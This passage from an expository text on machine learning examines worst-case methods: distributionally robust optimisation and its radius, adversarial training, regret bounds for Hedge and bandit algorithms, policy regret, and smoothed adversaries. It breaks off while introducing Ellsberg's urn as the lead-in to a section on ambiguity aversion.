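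Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, used the connection to improve the training itself. They replaced the limit on distance with a price. For each training example $z_i$, their program looks for the altered example $z$ that maximises

$$\ell(\theta,z)-\lambda\lVert z-z_i\rVert^2.$$

When the loss is smooth and the penalty $\lambda$ is large enough, the penalized loss has a single maximum, so gradient ascent finds the worst alteration. Mądry and colleagues could only conjecture that their method came close to it. But when $\lambda$ is large, the guarantee covers only small alterations.

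In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) also penalize the adversary for the distance it moves the data. They show that standard adversarial training, which alters each example separately by local search, moves the data farther than necessary unless the adversary is severely restricted. For example, suppose the attack moves one input from 0 to 3 and another, with the same label, from 2 to 1, for a total distance of 4. Moving the inputs from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3 produces the same data with a total distance of 2. A learner trained against the standard attack therefore prepares for something milder than the worst case for the same total distance. Their own method avoids this unnecessary movement by construction, and it consistently outperformed standard adversarial training in their experiments on regression, image classification and control.

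The formulation doesn't specify whether an attacker is changing the distribution. *Distributionally Robust Games* (2017) describes a single virtual player as both nature and an attacker, and interprets the radius as the limit on its "effort capacity". In *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making*, Chen, Yu and Haskell (2018) plan for the "most adversarial" distribution of rewards and probabilities, although the uncertainty comes only from the planner's poor estimates. To find out what such a method assumes, a reader has to look at how its designer chose the set.

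### Where the radius comes from

More data should shrink a confidence set. Kuhn and colleagues report that if a Wasserstein set must contain the true distribution with a stated probability, its radius falls roughly as $N^{-1/d}$ with $N$ examples and $d > 2$ features. Halving the radius takes $2^d$ times as much data, or 1,024 times with ten features. For linear models, other arguments justify a radius that falls as $N^{-1/2}$ regardless of the number of features.

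An attacker's reach does not depend on $N$. How far a pirate can crop a video of a boxing match depends on what viewers will tolerate, and that limit stays the same when the broadcaster doubles its collection of training videos.

Most of the theory concerns radii that shrink as the sample grows. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, observe that with such radii the method protects against overfitting (fitting accidents of the sample), not against a sizeable change in the data. A designer who uses this theory to justify a method, then advertises it as protection against differences at new hospitals, has changed the meaning of the radius from an allowance for sampling error to an allowance for a change in the data.

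A fixed radius does not prove that there is an attacker, though. A hospital network might keep the radius constant because it expects the next scanner to differ from the old ones by about as much as they differ from each other. The radius is then a guess about drift, not an attack budget. Nor is it a confidence set, since more scans from the old hospitals do not make the new scanner any more similar to the old ones. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas likewise advise a radius that shrinks as the sample grows when the aim is to avoid overfitting, and a constant one when it represents an expected mismatch after deployment.

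One method separates the attack budget from the allowance for drift. An adversary inspects the clean training data and replaces a fraction $\epsilon$ of it with arbitrary data. Later, the distribution may shift by up to a Wasserstein distance of $\rho$. Many earlier methods used one set of distributions around the corrupted data to cover both problems. Separating them matters because a learner should largely ignore a planted outlier but may need to prepare for a real patient with unusual data. Some robust methods give extra weight to extreme examples of either kind.

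Designers can also choose the radius by cross-validation. They train with several radii, measure each model's loss on held-back data, and keep the radius with the lowest loss. The resulting radius defines neither an attack budget nor a confidence set, because it isn't based on what an attacker can do and has no confidence level attached. If the held-back data come from the same source as the training data, cross-validation measures only how much robustness helps when the distribution stays the same. Holding back all the data from one hospital would test one real shift, but the result would apply to the next hospital only if the two were similar.

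The best radius can be only loosely related to the size of the shift. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) trains simulated agents to coordinate on a risky task and then changes how their environment responds to them. Under a change of size 0.4, agents trained with a radius of 0 earned an average return of 0.037, compared with 0.214 for a radius of 0.1 and 0.254 for a radius of 0.2. Larger radii brought diminishing gains, and robust agents did worse when the environment did not change. Most of the benefit came from a radius much smaller than 0.4, so robust training apparently helped for some reason other than including the new environment in its uncertainty set. The experiment used only three random seeds per setting.

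### Whether the data can respond to the model

The robust formula gives each model its own worst distribution, which is right when the adversary is a spammer who reads the filter. In *Distributionally robust stochastic optimal control*, Shapiro and Li (2024) start from the opposite assumption, that the probabilities do not depend on the decisions. In their example, demand does not depend on how much stock a firm holds. They still treat the robust version of the problem as a game against nature, an adversary that picks a distribution at every stage.

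If the data cannot respond to the choice of filter, the minimax rule may compare worst cases that cannot occur together. For example, it compares filter A's performance on mail full of links with filter B's performance on mail full of stock phrases, even though the same mail cannot be both.

For many problems the order of moves does not affect the answer. Kuhn and colleagues compare the usual formula with its reverse, in which nature moves first. When the two have the same value and each side has a best choice, the robust model is also the best model for the least favourable distribution alone, just as the minimax estimate of a proportion was best for its least favourable prior. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020) finds that nature gains no advantage from moving second in convex problems.

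This defends the robust learner as consistent, since the learner can now claim to be maximising expected utility under a single belief. It shows only that *some* distribution in the set would make the robust model a good choice, and the calculation picked that distribution because it is difficult. Kuhn and colleagues nevertheless think the result makes the model plausible.

Without convexity, the order of moves matters. An owner who must install one filter and cannot choose it at random has a worst-case loss of 30 if the mail can change in response to the filter. If the mail is fixed first and the owner knows $p$, the worst case is 25. An owner who prepares for a loss of 30 from nature is guarding against a response that cannot occur. Neural networks are not convex in their parameters, so the same objection may apply to them.

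### A bound on the true loss

Kuhn and colleagues mention evidence from psychology in favour of worst-case rules, but most of their case for the statistical reading rests on theorems. The simplest is almost immediate. Suppose a procedure for building confidence sets captures the true distribution $P_0$ with a probability of at least $1-\eta$. Whenever it succeeds, the true expected loss of any model is at most the model's worst case over the set, because $P_0$ is one of the distributions in the maximum. So with a probability of at least $1-\eta$,

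$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(\theta,Z)]\ \le\ \max_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(\theta,Z)]\quad\text{for every model }\theta.$$

Minimax learning picks the model with the lowest such bound. The bound is a guarantee whether or not there is an adversary, and it is useful to a bank or hospital that must promise a maximum error rate.

But the model with the lowest bound need not have the lowest loss. After three weeks without links, the owner who wants 99% confidence installs B, because the upper bound on the loss is 30 for B and 33.5 for A. If $p$ is in fact 0.1, the loss is 29 with B and 13 with A. The choice also depends on the confidence level, since an owner who settles for 95% installs A on the same evidence. The theorem doesn't determine which level to use, and the 99% is how often the procedure would succeed over many repetitions. An owner who has other reasons to expect links, or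 not to, can disagree with that figure.

The owner can also get a bound more easily, by training an ordinary model and testing it on messages kept out of training. With 1,000 independent test messages, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 3.9 percentage points above the measured one. This works for any model, however the owner trained it. So wanting a guarantee is not by itself a reason to prefer minimax training, except perhaps where data are too scarce to set any aside.

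The sets the theorem requires may be impractical too. An image has thousands of features, and at a rate of $N^{-1/d}$ no realistic amount of data would shrink the radius noticeably. Some methods replace Wasserstein sets with sets that let nature change only how common each observed example is. If measurements are continuous, those sets never contain the true distribution, because they give no probability to values outside the sample, such as a new patient's exact blood pressure. Kuhn and colleagues describe other proofs that give bounds for both kinds of set, usually by limiting how complicated the model can be.

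All these guarantees assume that the examples are drawn independently from the distribution on which the model will be used. The survey does not cover models trained in one place and used in another. A hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere may have little use for a bound on the loss at the original hospitals.

### Worst cases as penalties

Another defence points to what the robust formula does to the model. Regularisation means adding a penalty to the training loss to discourage models that fit the sample too closely, and it has a long record of success. The term $\rho\lVert w\rVert$ in the Wasserstein formula is such a penalty, of a kind that statisticians already used. The sets that reweight observed examples lead to a different one. If the radius $r$ limits the average squared change in the examples' relative weights, Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst case is at most

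$$\text{average loss}+\sqrt{r}\times\text{standard deviation of the loss},$$

and very close to it when $r$ is small.

Suppose one model has an average loss of 10 on the sample with a standard deviation of 8, and another has an average of 11 with a standard deviation of 2. A natural choice is $\sqrt{r} = 2/\sqrt{N}$, which makes the penalty about two standard errors of the average. With 100 examples, the penalized losses are 11.6 and 11.4, so the learner chooses the second model. With 10,000 examples, they are 10.16 and 11.04, so it chooses the first. That seems sensible, because an average of 10,000 erratic losses is much more reliable than an average of 100.

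The equivalence explains why robust training often works when nothing shifts. It doesn't show that the worst case is the *reason* it works, since the same penalty can follow from an ordinary belief. Logistic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Minimising the average loss plus $\rho\lVert w\rVert$ therefore finds the most probable weights for someone whose prior density is proportional to

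$$e^{-N\rho\lVert w\rVert}.$$

A person with this prior thinks small weights are more likely than large ones, which is often reasonable, and has no opinion about adversaries.

If the radius shrinks as $1/N$, the prior is the same for every sample size. If it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, as it does in confidence sets for linear models, the prior favors small weights more strongly the more data the designer plans to collect. The minimax estimate of a drug's success rate had the same peculiarity, since it added more imaginary patients for larger trials. A learner who wants the penalty for its practical benefits can avoid this by choosing the prior directly. If cross-validation sets the penalty, its performance on the held-back data justifies it, and that justification doesn't depend on interpreting the penalty as a worst case.

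### Covering a shift without being ready for it

Neither defence deals with data that have changed since training. Li, Mao and colleagues prove a bound for that case. Let $P_S$ be the source of the training data and $P_T$ the distribution that the model later meets. Apart from sampling error and a term that compares how hard the two distributions are, a robust model's loss under $P_T$ exceeds the best achievable by at most

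$$L\times(\text{distance from }P_T\text{ to the set around }P_S)+\text{penalty}(r),$$

where $L$ is the steepest slope of the loss. Ordinary training has a corresponding bound with the full distance from $P_S$ to $P_T$ and no penalty. A larger radius brings the set closer to $P_T$, and once the set includes $P_T$ the first term disappears. The penalty meanwhile grows, because it measures how much a worst-case shift of size $r$ would hurt the model that is best for the source.

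These are upper limits, and a method with a lower limit can still do no better. Li, Mao and colleagues give a small example themselves. A learner picks a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and has a loss of $|1-xz|$, and in training $z$ is always 1. Ordinary training picks $x = 1$, which has no loss. The worst case within a Wasserstein distance of $r$ is

$$1-x+rx=1-(1-r)x,$$

so for any radius below 1 the robust learner also picks $x = 1$. If $z$ later rises to 1.5, both learners lose 0.5. A radius of 0.9 includes this shift comfortably and makes no difference. As soon as the radius passes 1, the robust learner jumps to $x = 0$ and loses 1 whatever $z$ turns out to be.

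Robust satisficing is a newer alternative in which the learner accepts a training loss higher by a tolerance $\epsilon$ in exchange for a loss that grows more slowly as the data move away. In the example, the learner picks $x = 1-\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the loss at $z = 1.5$ is only 0.2, but if $z$ falls to 0.5 the loss is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the other two learners. Which method is better depends on the direction in which the data move.

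Their general comparison supports the same conclusion. Distributionally robust optimisation has the advantage when the learner knows the size of the shift but not its direction, while robust satisficing can have the advantage when the learner knows the direction but badly underestimates the size. They note that reliable learning is generally impossible with no information about the shift beyond the training sample. A learner therefore needs some belief about how the world will change before choosing a radius, and that belief may be useful for more than setting the boundary of a set.

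### Experiments on changes nobody chose

*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) showed early on that robust training over reweightings of the training examples can produce the same classifier as ordinary training. Suppose any example may become up to five times as common, and a classifier gets each example either right or wrong. The worst reweighting makes the mistakes five times as common, so a classifier with 4% errors has a worst case of 20%, and one with 6% errors has a worst case of 30%. The ranking never changes, so both methods pick the same classifier. Hu and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a broad family of reweighting sets. They concluded that the sets were too wide, because real changes seldom single out exactly the examples that a model gets wrong.

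Their remedy was to let nature reweight whole groups of examples. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) did this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, with groups that the designer names in advance. Each group's weight rises with its loss, like the hospital weights in the CT program. In one experiment, networks had to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph had blond hair. Few of the blond people in the training photographs were men, and ordinary networks did badly on blond men. The table gives accuracy on new photographs.

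| Training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, usual regularisation | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Robust over groups, usual regularisation | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, strong regularisation | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Robust over groups, strong regularisation | 93.5% | 86.7% |

With the usual regularisation, both networks fitted nearly every training photograph, so every group's loss was too small to shift the group weights much. Strong regularisation alone did not help the worst group either. Combining it with group weighting more than doubled that group's accuracy and lowered average accuracy by about one percentage point.

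The robust network is easy to defend on expected-utility grounds. Blond men were about 1% of the photographs. If accuracy on everyone else stays the same, the robust network makes fewer mistakes overall once their share passes roughly 4%. A designer has a reason to use it if they think such a rise is likely, or if they believe a system should not fail one group so badly whatever its share. The method succeeds because someone knew which groups mattered, and it does not protect a group that nobody listed.

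In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models under 213 conditions to see whether protection against artificial changes carries over to natural ones. Some conditions were synthetic, such as added noise or adversarial alterations. Others used photographs that differed for ordinary reasons, such as coming from a newly collected test set. Models that score higher on the standard test usually do better under other conditions too, so Taori and colleagues counted a model as robust only if it was more accurate than its standard score predicted.

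"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" reports that robustness to synthetic shifts transferred little or not at all to natural ones. Most robustness methods, including adversarial training, gave no extra protection against natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data sometimes helped, but it fell far short of closing the accuracy gap. An attack budget is therefore a poor substitute for a set of plausible shifts, even though the same formula, with the same kind of radius, can describe both. The study covers only image classifiers available by 2020, and much larger training sets have since become normal.

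Differences between groups remain large for recent models of tabular data. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares methods on five benchmarks and reports each method's mean score and its score on the worst subpopulation. These are the averages for some standard methods.

| Method | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|
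| Neural network, ordinary training | 72.1 | 44.7 |
| XGBoost (combined decision trees) | 72.9 | 46.0 |
| CatBoost (combined decision trees) | 72.8 | 46.0 |
| TabICL (pretrained on many tables) | 73.6 | 47.5 |

The worst score is about 26 or 27 points below the mean for every method, and the newest kind of model has barely narrowed the gap. TabICL is best on both measures, which fits the pattern Taori and colleagues found with images, where general accuracy and accuracy after a shift tended to rise together.

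The choice of ordinary method can matter a good deal on a single benchmark. On Bank, XGBoost scores 33.9 on its worst subpopulation and the plain neural network scores 42.0, although neither is designed for the worst case. The neural network also has the higher mean, 71.9 compared with 68.7, so choosing the model that does better on average would raise the worst-subpopulation score by about eight points. A robust method that beat XGBoost's worst score by five points on such data would still do worse than the ordinary network.

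## Online learning and guarantees for every sequence

The guarantees for confidence sets assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Online learning drops that assumption. In each round, a learner chooses one of $N$ options, such as which filter to apply to a message, and then sees the loss that every option would have incurred. The losses lie between 0 and 1 and may follow any pattern. Researchers usually describe them as an adversary's choices.

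No algorithm can guarantee a small total loss under these conditions, because every option might do badly in every round. The learner instead tries to keep its regret small, where regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed option in hindsight. Savage's version of regret compared acts before anyone knew the facts.

### Exponential weights

The standard algorithm, known as Hedge or exponential weights, has four steps:

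1. Give every option a weight of 1.
2. Choose an option at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. Find out each option's loss $\ell$ and multiply its weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$.
4. Return to step 2.

The number $\eta$ is the learning rate. If it is 0.0235 and one of two options has lost 100 more than the other, the learner still chooses the worse one about 9% of the time. The program that trained the COVID-19 detector used the same rule, with the sign reversed, for its hospital weights, so its fictitious adversary was also an online learner.

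*Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) bounds the regret in a few lines by tracking the sum of the weights. Let $L^*$ be the total loss of the best option after $T$ rounds, and $H$ the learner's total expected loss.

- The sum starts at $N$. It ends no lower than $e^{-\eta L^*}$, because the best option's weight alone is that large.
- In a round where the learner's expected loss is $h$, the update multiplies the sum by at most $e^{-\eta h+\eta^2/8}$. This follows from Hoeffding's lemma, a fact about averages of numbers in a limited range.

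Together these give $e^{-\eta L^*}\le N e^{-\eta H+\eta^2T/8}$, and taking logarithms gives

$$H-L^*\ \le\ \frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, where it equals $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. With two options and 10,000 rounds, this is about 59, or 0.006 per round.

Losses in the two-filter example range from 10 to 40, a span of 30, so the limit there is 30 times as large, or about 0.18 per round. The table gives average losses over 10,000 rounds.

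| Share of rounds with distribution 2 | Always A | Always B | Exponential weights, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 29 | 13.2 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 25.2 |
| 90% | 37 | 21 | 21.2 |

The owner does not need to know the share in advance. On any sequence of mail, one of the two filters has an average loss of 25 or less, so the owner's average loss is at most 25.2, close to the value of the game against a hostile spammer. When distribution 2 is rare, the owner loses only slightly more than someone who knew that from the start. A bound this tight requires many rounds and quick feedback. Over ten rounds, the owner's average loss is only guaranteed to be at most 5.6 above the better filter's.

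### A proof without an opponent

Each step of the proof is arithmetic on the losses, whatever produced them, and doesn't depend on anyone's aims, knowledge or rationality. In the slides for *Machine Learning Theory. Lecture 7*, Koolen sums up the approach as "There is only the data". Koolen has an adversary reveal the losses, while de Rooij and colleagues have nature reveal them. In *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates* (2025), the losses are arbitrary, chosen "possibly by an adversary who knows the agent's algorithm". The mathematics is the same under all these descriptions, and "adversarial" means that the bound holds for every sequence.

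The one restriction is that the losses in a round may depend on the learner's weights but not on the option the learner has just drawn. A spammer who sees the installed filter before sending the mail violates this restriction, as he did when he defeated the owner's coin toss.

Even the proof that no algorithm can do much better needs only a fair coin. Suppose the coin decides in each round which of two options loses 1 while the other loses 0. Any learner will lose 5,000 on average over 10,000 rounds, but the option that turns out better by luck will lose only about 4,960 on average. Every algorithm therefore has an average regret of about 40, and none can guarantee less. No learner could have avoided this regret, because the coin is unpredictable.

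### What the guarantee justifies

A learner that uses exponential weights cannot end up far behind the best fixed option, but this doesn't mean the learner should choose the algorithm with the best guarantee.

Follow-the-leader, a simpler algorithm, always picks the option with the smallest total loss so far. De Rooij and colleagues point out that on independent random losses with one option better on average, the lead changes only finitely often, so the algorithm's regret stays bounded. But they describe a sequence on which it does badly. One option loses ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, while the other loses 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. From the second round onwards, the leader loses 1 in every round.

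*On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2018) studies exponential weights with a decreasing learning rate, $\eta_t=2\sqrt{\ln N/t}$. Its regret guarantee is weaker, $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, or 83 for two options and 10,000 rounds. The table compares the regret of the three algorithms on two sequences of that length.

| Algorithm | One option always loses 0, the other 1 | Alternating losses |
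|---|---|---|
| Follow-the-leader | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Exponential weights, fixed rate | 30 | 30 |
| Exponential weights, falling rate | 1.1 | 41 |

The fixed rate has the best guarantee of the three. But a learner who expects one of these two sequences and cares about expected regret should prefer follow-the-leader to the fixed rate unless the alternating sequence has a probability above about 0.6%. An opponent might well produce losses that switch in step with the leader, but there is no particular reason to expect such losses from nature. Choosing the fixed rate for its guarantee therefore requires either a belief that bad sequences are likely enough or some other argument for caution.

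The falling rate beats follow-the-leader once the alternating sequence has a probability of about one in 8,000, so it is worth using even if an opponent seems very unlikely. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that with random losses and at least three options, its regret stays below $(4\ln N+25)/\Delta$ however long the game lasts, where $\Delta$ is the average gap between the best option and the next best. With ten options and a gap of 0.1, this limit is 342. It is lower than the guarantee for arbitrary losses only after about 50,000 rounds, though the true regret may be well below both. FlipFlop, from De Rooij and colleagues, alternates between follow-the-leader and a version of exponential weights. Its regret is within a constant factor of the smaller of follow-the-leader's regret and the other method's guarantee.

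Beliefs and guarantees don't conflict when the loss is logarithmic. Suppose the options are weather forecasters, and a forecaster who gave probability $q$ to what happened loses $-\ln q$. A Bayesian who starts by thinking the $N$ forecasters equally credible gives any sequence of weather at least $1/N$ of the probability that the best forecaster gave it. The Bayesian's total regret is therefore at most $\ln N$ for every sequence of any length, or about 0.69 with two forecasters. The Bayesian's method is exponential weights with $\eta=1$, and Koolen presents exponential weights as a generalisation of Bayes' rule.

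### Losses that react to earlier choices

An opponent is oblivious if the losses of each option do not depend on the learner's earlier choices, and adaptive if they may. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that regret loses much of its meaning in the adaptive case, because it compares the learner with someone who plays a different option while the opponent still reacts to the learner's choices.

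Regret can overstate or understate what a different fixed choice would have gained. Suppose the owner runs filter B every day and a spammer who can see it sends stock phrases. On that mail A would have lost 10 instead of 30, so the owner's regret is 20 a day. But if the owner had installed A, the spammer would have sent links and the loss would have been 40. The lender whose retraining settled at a cutoff of 6 has zero regret on the applications that arrive, although a cutoff of 7 would have avoided the 10% of decisions that are wrong.

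Arora and colleagues add that an algorithm can reduce its regret by provoking losses that are equally bad for all options. Such an algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". They propose policy regret instead. Let $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ be the loss in round $t$ after the choices $x_1,\dots,x_t$, and let $X_t$ be what the learner actually chooses. Policy regret against fixed options is

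$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right]-\min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

Ordinary regret has $f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)$ in the second sum, which replaces only the current choice with $y$ and keeps the earlier choices. In the examples above, the owner's policy regret is zero, and the lender's is 1,000 mistakes per 10,000 applications.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) goes further and claims that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive opponent, which is too strong for a zero-sum game. The bound for exponential weights holds whatever mail arrives, and for any mail, some filter averages 25 or less. So the owner averages at most 25.2 even against a spammer who reacts to past filters, provided each draw stays secret until the mail has gone out. Ordinary regret is most misleading when people react without being hostile, as loan applicants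 do.

### When the first move settles everything

No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every adaptive opponent. For example, a gardener might spray a seedling each day with one of two products, one of which kills the seedling if used first but is harmless later. The loss is 1 on each day the plant is dead and 0 on each day it is alive, whichever product the gardener uses that day. A gardener who can't tell the products apart has an even chance of killing the plant, so the expected loss over 10,000 days is about 5,000. Using the safe product throughout would have given a loss of zero. The gardener's ordinary regret is still zero, because the two products do equally well on every day.

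Arora and colleagues prove their theorem with an opponent of this kind. The learner first chooses option $y$ with some probability $p$, and the opponent sets every later loss to 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Policy regret then grows in proportion to $T$. The opponent can pick the $y$ that the learner is most likely to try first, but the gardener's problem shows that an irreversible mistake is enough, even without a hostile opponent. If a coin decides which product is fatal, every gardener still expects to lose about 5,000.

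### Opponents with short memories

Policy regret can grow more slowly than $T$ if the losses depend only on the current choice and the previous $m$. Arora and colleagues turn an ordinary algorithm into one for this case by making it hold each choice for a block of $\tau$ rounds. At the end of the block the algorithm receives the average loss, as if a single round had passed. Only the first $m$ rounds of a block still reflect earlier choices. If the original algorithm has a regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the new one has a policy regret of at most

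$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

Longer blocks reduce the second term but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. When $R(J)$ grows as $\sqrt{J}$, the best $\tau$ grows as $T^{1/3}$ and policy regret grows as $T^{2/3}$.

With two options, a million rounds and $m=1$, the limit is about 43,000, or 0.043 a round. The ordinary limit for the same basic algorithm is about 3,100. Arora and colleagues had no lower bounds, so they could not tell how much of this difference was unavoidable.

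A penalty for switching from one option to another is an example of an opponent with a memory of one round, even though no other person is involved. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) models the opponent as a fixed rule that maps the learner's last $m$ policies to a reply. If the learner keeps to one policy, the reply soon becomes constant, much as a deployed model $\theta$ produces the data $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ in performative prediction. The best fixed policy is then the one a learner who commits first would choose.

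A fixed option can be a weak standard of comparison, though. Suppose the spammer always sends what yesterday's filter would have missed. Running A every day gives an average loss of 40, and running B every day gives 30. An owner who alternates uses A against stock phrases and B against links, for an average loss of 15.

*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) instead lets the opponent remember everything but requires that the total size of its reactions grow no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. This covers an opponent who makes many slight adjustments, but not one who remembers only the previous round and reacts strongly to it. Neither model covers the gardener's plant.

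### Algorithms for random and arbitrary losses

In many problems the learner sees only the loss of the option it chose. A doctor who gives a patient one drug does not find out how another would have worked. Researchers call these bandit problems, after a slang term for slot machines. Good algorithms have regret that grows as $\ln T$ when the losses are random with fixed averages, but the best possible rate for arbitrary losses is $\sqrt{T}$. For years it was unclear whether one algorithm could achieve both rates if the type of losses was not specified in advance.

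Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, showed that one can. Their algorithm first corrects for the losses it does not see by dividing each observed loss by the probability of the choice. A loss of 0.5 from an option chosen with probability 0.1 counts as 5, and options not chosen count as 0, which makes the estimates right on average. If $\hat L_i$ is the estimated total for option $i$, the next probability of choosing it is

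$$w_i=\frac{4}{\eta_t^2(\hat L_i-x)^2},\qquad \eta_t=\frac{2}{\sqrt t},$$

where $x$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. On random losses, an option that is worse by $\Delta$ on average falls behind by about $\Delta t$, so its probability is roughly $1/(\Delta^2t)$. Each use of it costs $\Delta$. The cost in round $t$ is therefore about $1/(\Delta t)$, which adds up to $\ln T/\Delta$.

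The table gives the limits that Zimmert and Seldin prove for this version of the algorithm with two options. In the random case, the gap is 0.2.

| Rounds | Arbitrary losses | Random losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 567 | 295 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,658 | 406 |

This protection seems to weaken the guarantees only slightly. With a refined estimate of the losses, the bound for random losses is eventually within a factor of 2 of the best possible, and the bound for arbitrary losses is within a factor of 15. The proof for random losses assumes a single best option, although experiments suggest this assumption is unnecessary. If an attacker corrupts random losses by a total amount $C$, the bound rises by at most $2C$, and for large $C$ it grows only as $\sqrt{C}$.

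In simulations with random losses averaging near one half, Tsallis-INF did only slightly worse than Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with the probability that it is the best, given the learner's beliefs. Zimmert and Seldin then constructed losses whose averages changed over time while the gaps between options stayed fixed. On these losses, the regret of Thompson sampling grew almost in proportion to $T$. Thompson sampling is usually run with beliefs that rule out such changes. A Bayesian who anticipated the changes and allowed for them might have done well, but Tsallis-INF does not require its user to anticipate them.

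Another drawback is that these bounds concern pseudo-regret, which compares the learner with the option that is best on average, not the one that turns out best in a particular run. With the fair coin, any learner has a pseudo-regret of zero but an expected regret of about 40. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) stresses that a bound on pseudo-regret does not bound expected regret. Zimmert and Seldin report that Auer and Chiang proved in 2016 that an algorithm with the best pseudo-regret on random losses cannot also have the best expected regret against adaptive opponents. Neither quantity is policy regret, so Tsallis-INF offers the gardener no protection.

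Some learners only need to name the best option at the end, for instance after a trial of several drugs. *Does 1/2-Tsallis-INF Also Work Well for Best-Arm Identification?* (2026) notes that the regret analysis does not directly give the probability of naming the right one. Zimmert and Seldin credit Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues with showing in 2018 that no learner can achieve the best rates for this task on both random and arbitrary losses. *Best of both worlds* (2026) measures how much harder the random case becomes for a learner who must also be ready for arbitrary losses. In this task, a learner who is confident that the losses are random therefore has a reason to give up protection against arbitrary ones.

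### Opponents who cannot aim precisely

For some problems, no algorithm has a useful guarantee for every sequence. Suppose a learner must say whether each number it sees, between 0 and 1, is above a hidden cutoff. An opponent first presents ½, then keeps presenting the midpoint of the interval where the cutoff could still be, tossing a coin each time to decide the right answer. Every learner is wrong half the time, yet some cutoff fits all the answers, so the regret after 10,000 rounds is about 5,000. To do this, the opponent has to specify numbers to about 10,000 binary digits.

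Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021) take away that precision in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*. In each round, the opponent chooses a distribution from which the input is drawn at random. The distribution must be $\sigma$-smooth, meaning that it gives no region more than $1/\sigma$ times the probability it would have under a uniform distribution. At $\sigma=1$ the inputs are uniformly random, and as $\sigma$ approaches 0 the opponent regains full control. With $\sigma=0.01$, an input lands in a given region of width 0.0001 with probability at most 1%, so the opponent cannot keep placing inputs in the shrinking gap where the cutoff might be.

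The regret is then roughly $\sqrt{Td\ln(1/\sigma)}$, ignoring constants and smaller terms. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the set of rules is and equals 1 for cutoffs. Over 10,000 rounds this gives about 215 for $\sigma=0.01$ and 303 for $\sigma=0.0001$, so an opponent with a hundred times the precision increases the regret by only about 40%. The result holds even if the opponent sees all the learner's past choices.

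Haghtalab and colleagues motivate the approach with the simplex method, a standard way of solving planning problems. It is fast in practice, but contrived inputs make it extremely slow, so a designer who considered only the worst case would reject it. Smoothness is plausible for inputs from nature because they contain measurement error, but it is less plausible for inputs from an attacker who can set every byte of a file exactly.

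The learner may also need to know the base measure, the distribution relative to which the opponent's distributions are smooth. Haghtalab and colleagues use the uniform distribution, but real inputs such as photographs are far from uniform. Liu and Roy (2026), in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*, study forecasters who don't know the base measure and whose loss is $-\ln q$, as in the weather example. They prove that not knowing it makes learning harder for some natural sets of forecasts. Their bound is better for opponents who commit in advance than for those who react. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses* (2026) studies whether the average regret per round can still shrink to zero when the base measure is unknown and the opponent may choose the right answers freely.

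Making an algorithm computationally efficient can weaken its regret guarantee. The analysis of an efficient algorithm in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) includes a regret term of order $d\sqrt{T/\sigma}$. For cutoffs over 10,000 rounds, this term is about 1,000 when $\sigma=0.01$ and 10,000 when $\sigma=0.0001$. The larger value guarantees nothing, because even a learner who is wrong in every round has regret of at most 10,000.

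## Ambiguity aversion and the suspicion of an opponent

A guarantee about average loss over 10,000 rounds is little help to a hospital that must choose one model once. The hospital might still want to plan for the worst case, even though nobody is choosing the distribution of its scans. The best-known defence of doing so is ambiguity aversion, the preference for known probabilities over unknown ones.

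### Ellsberg's three-colour urn

Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People make two choices between bets on the colour of a ball drawn at random. The table shows what each bet pays.

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1: bet on red | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| Choice 1: bet on black | $0 | $1 | $0 |
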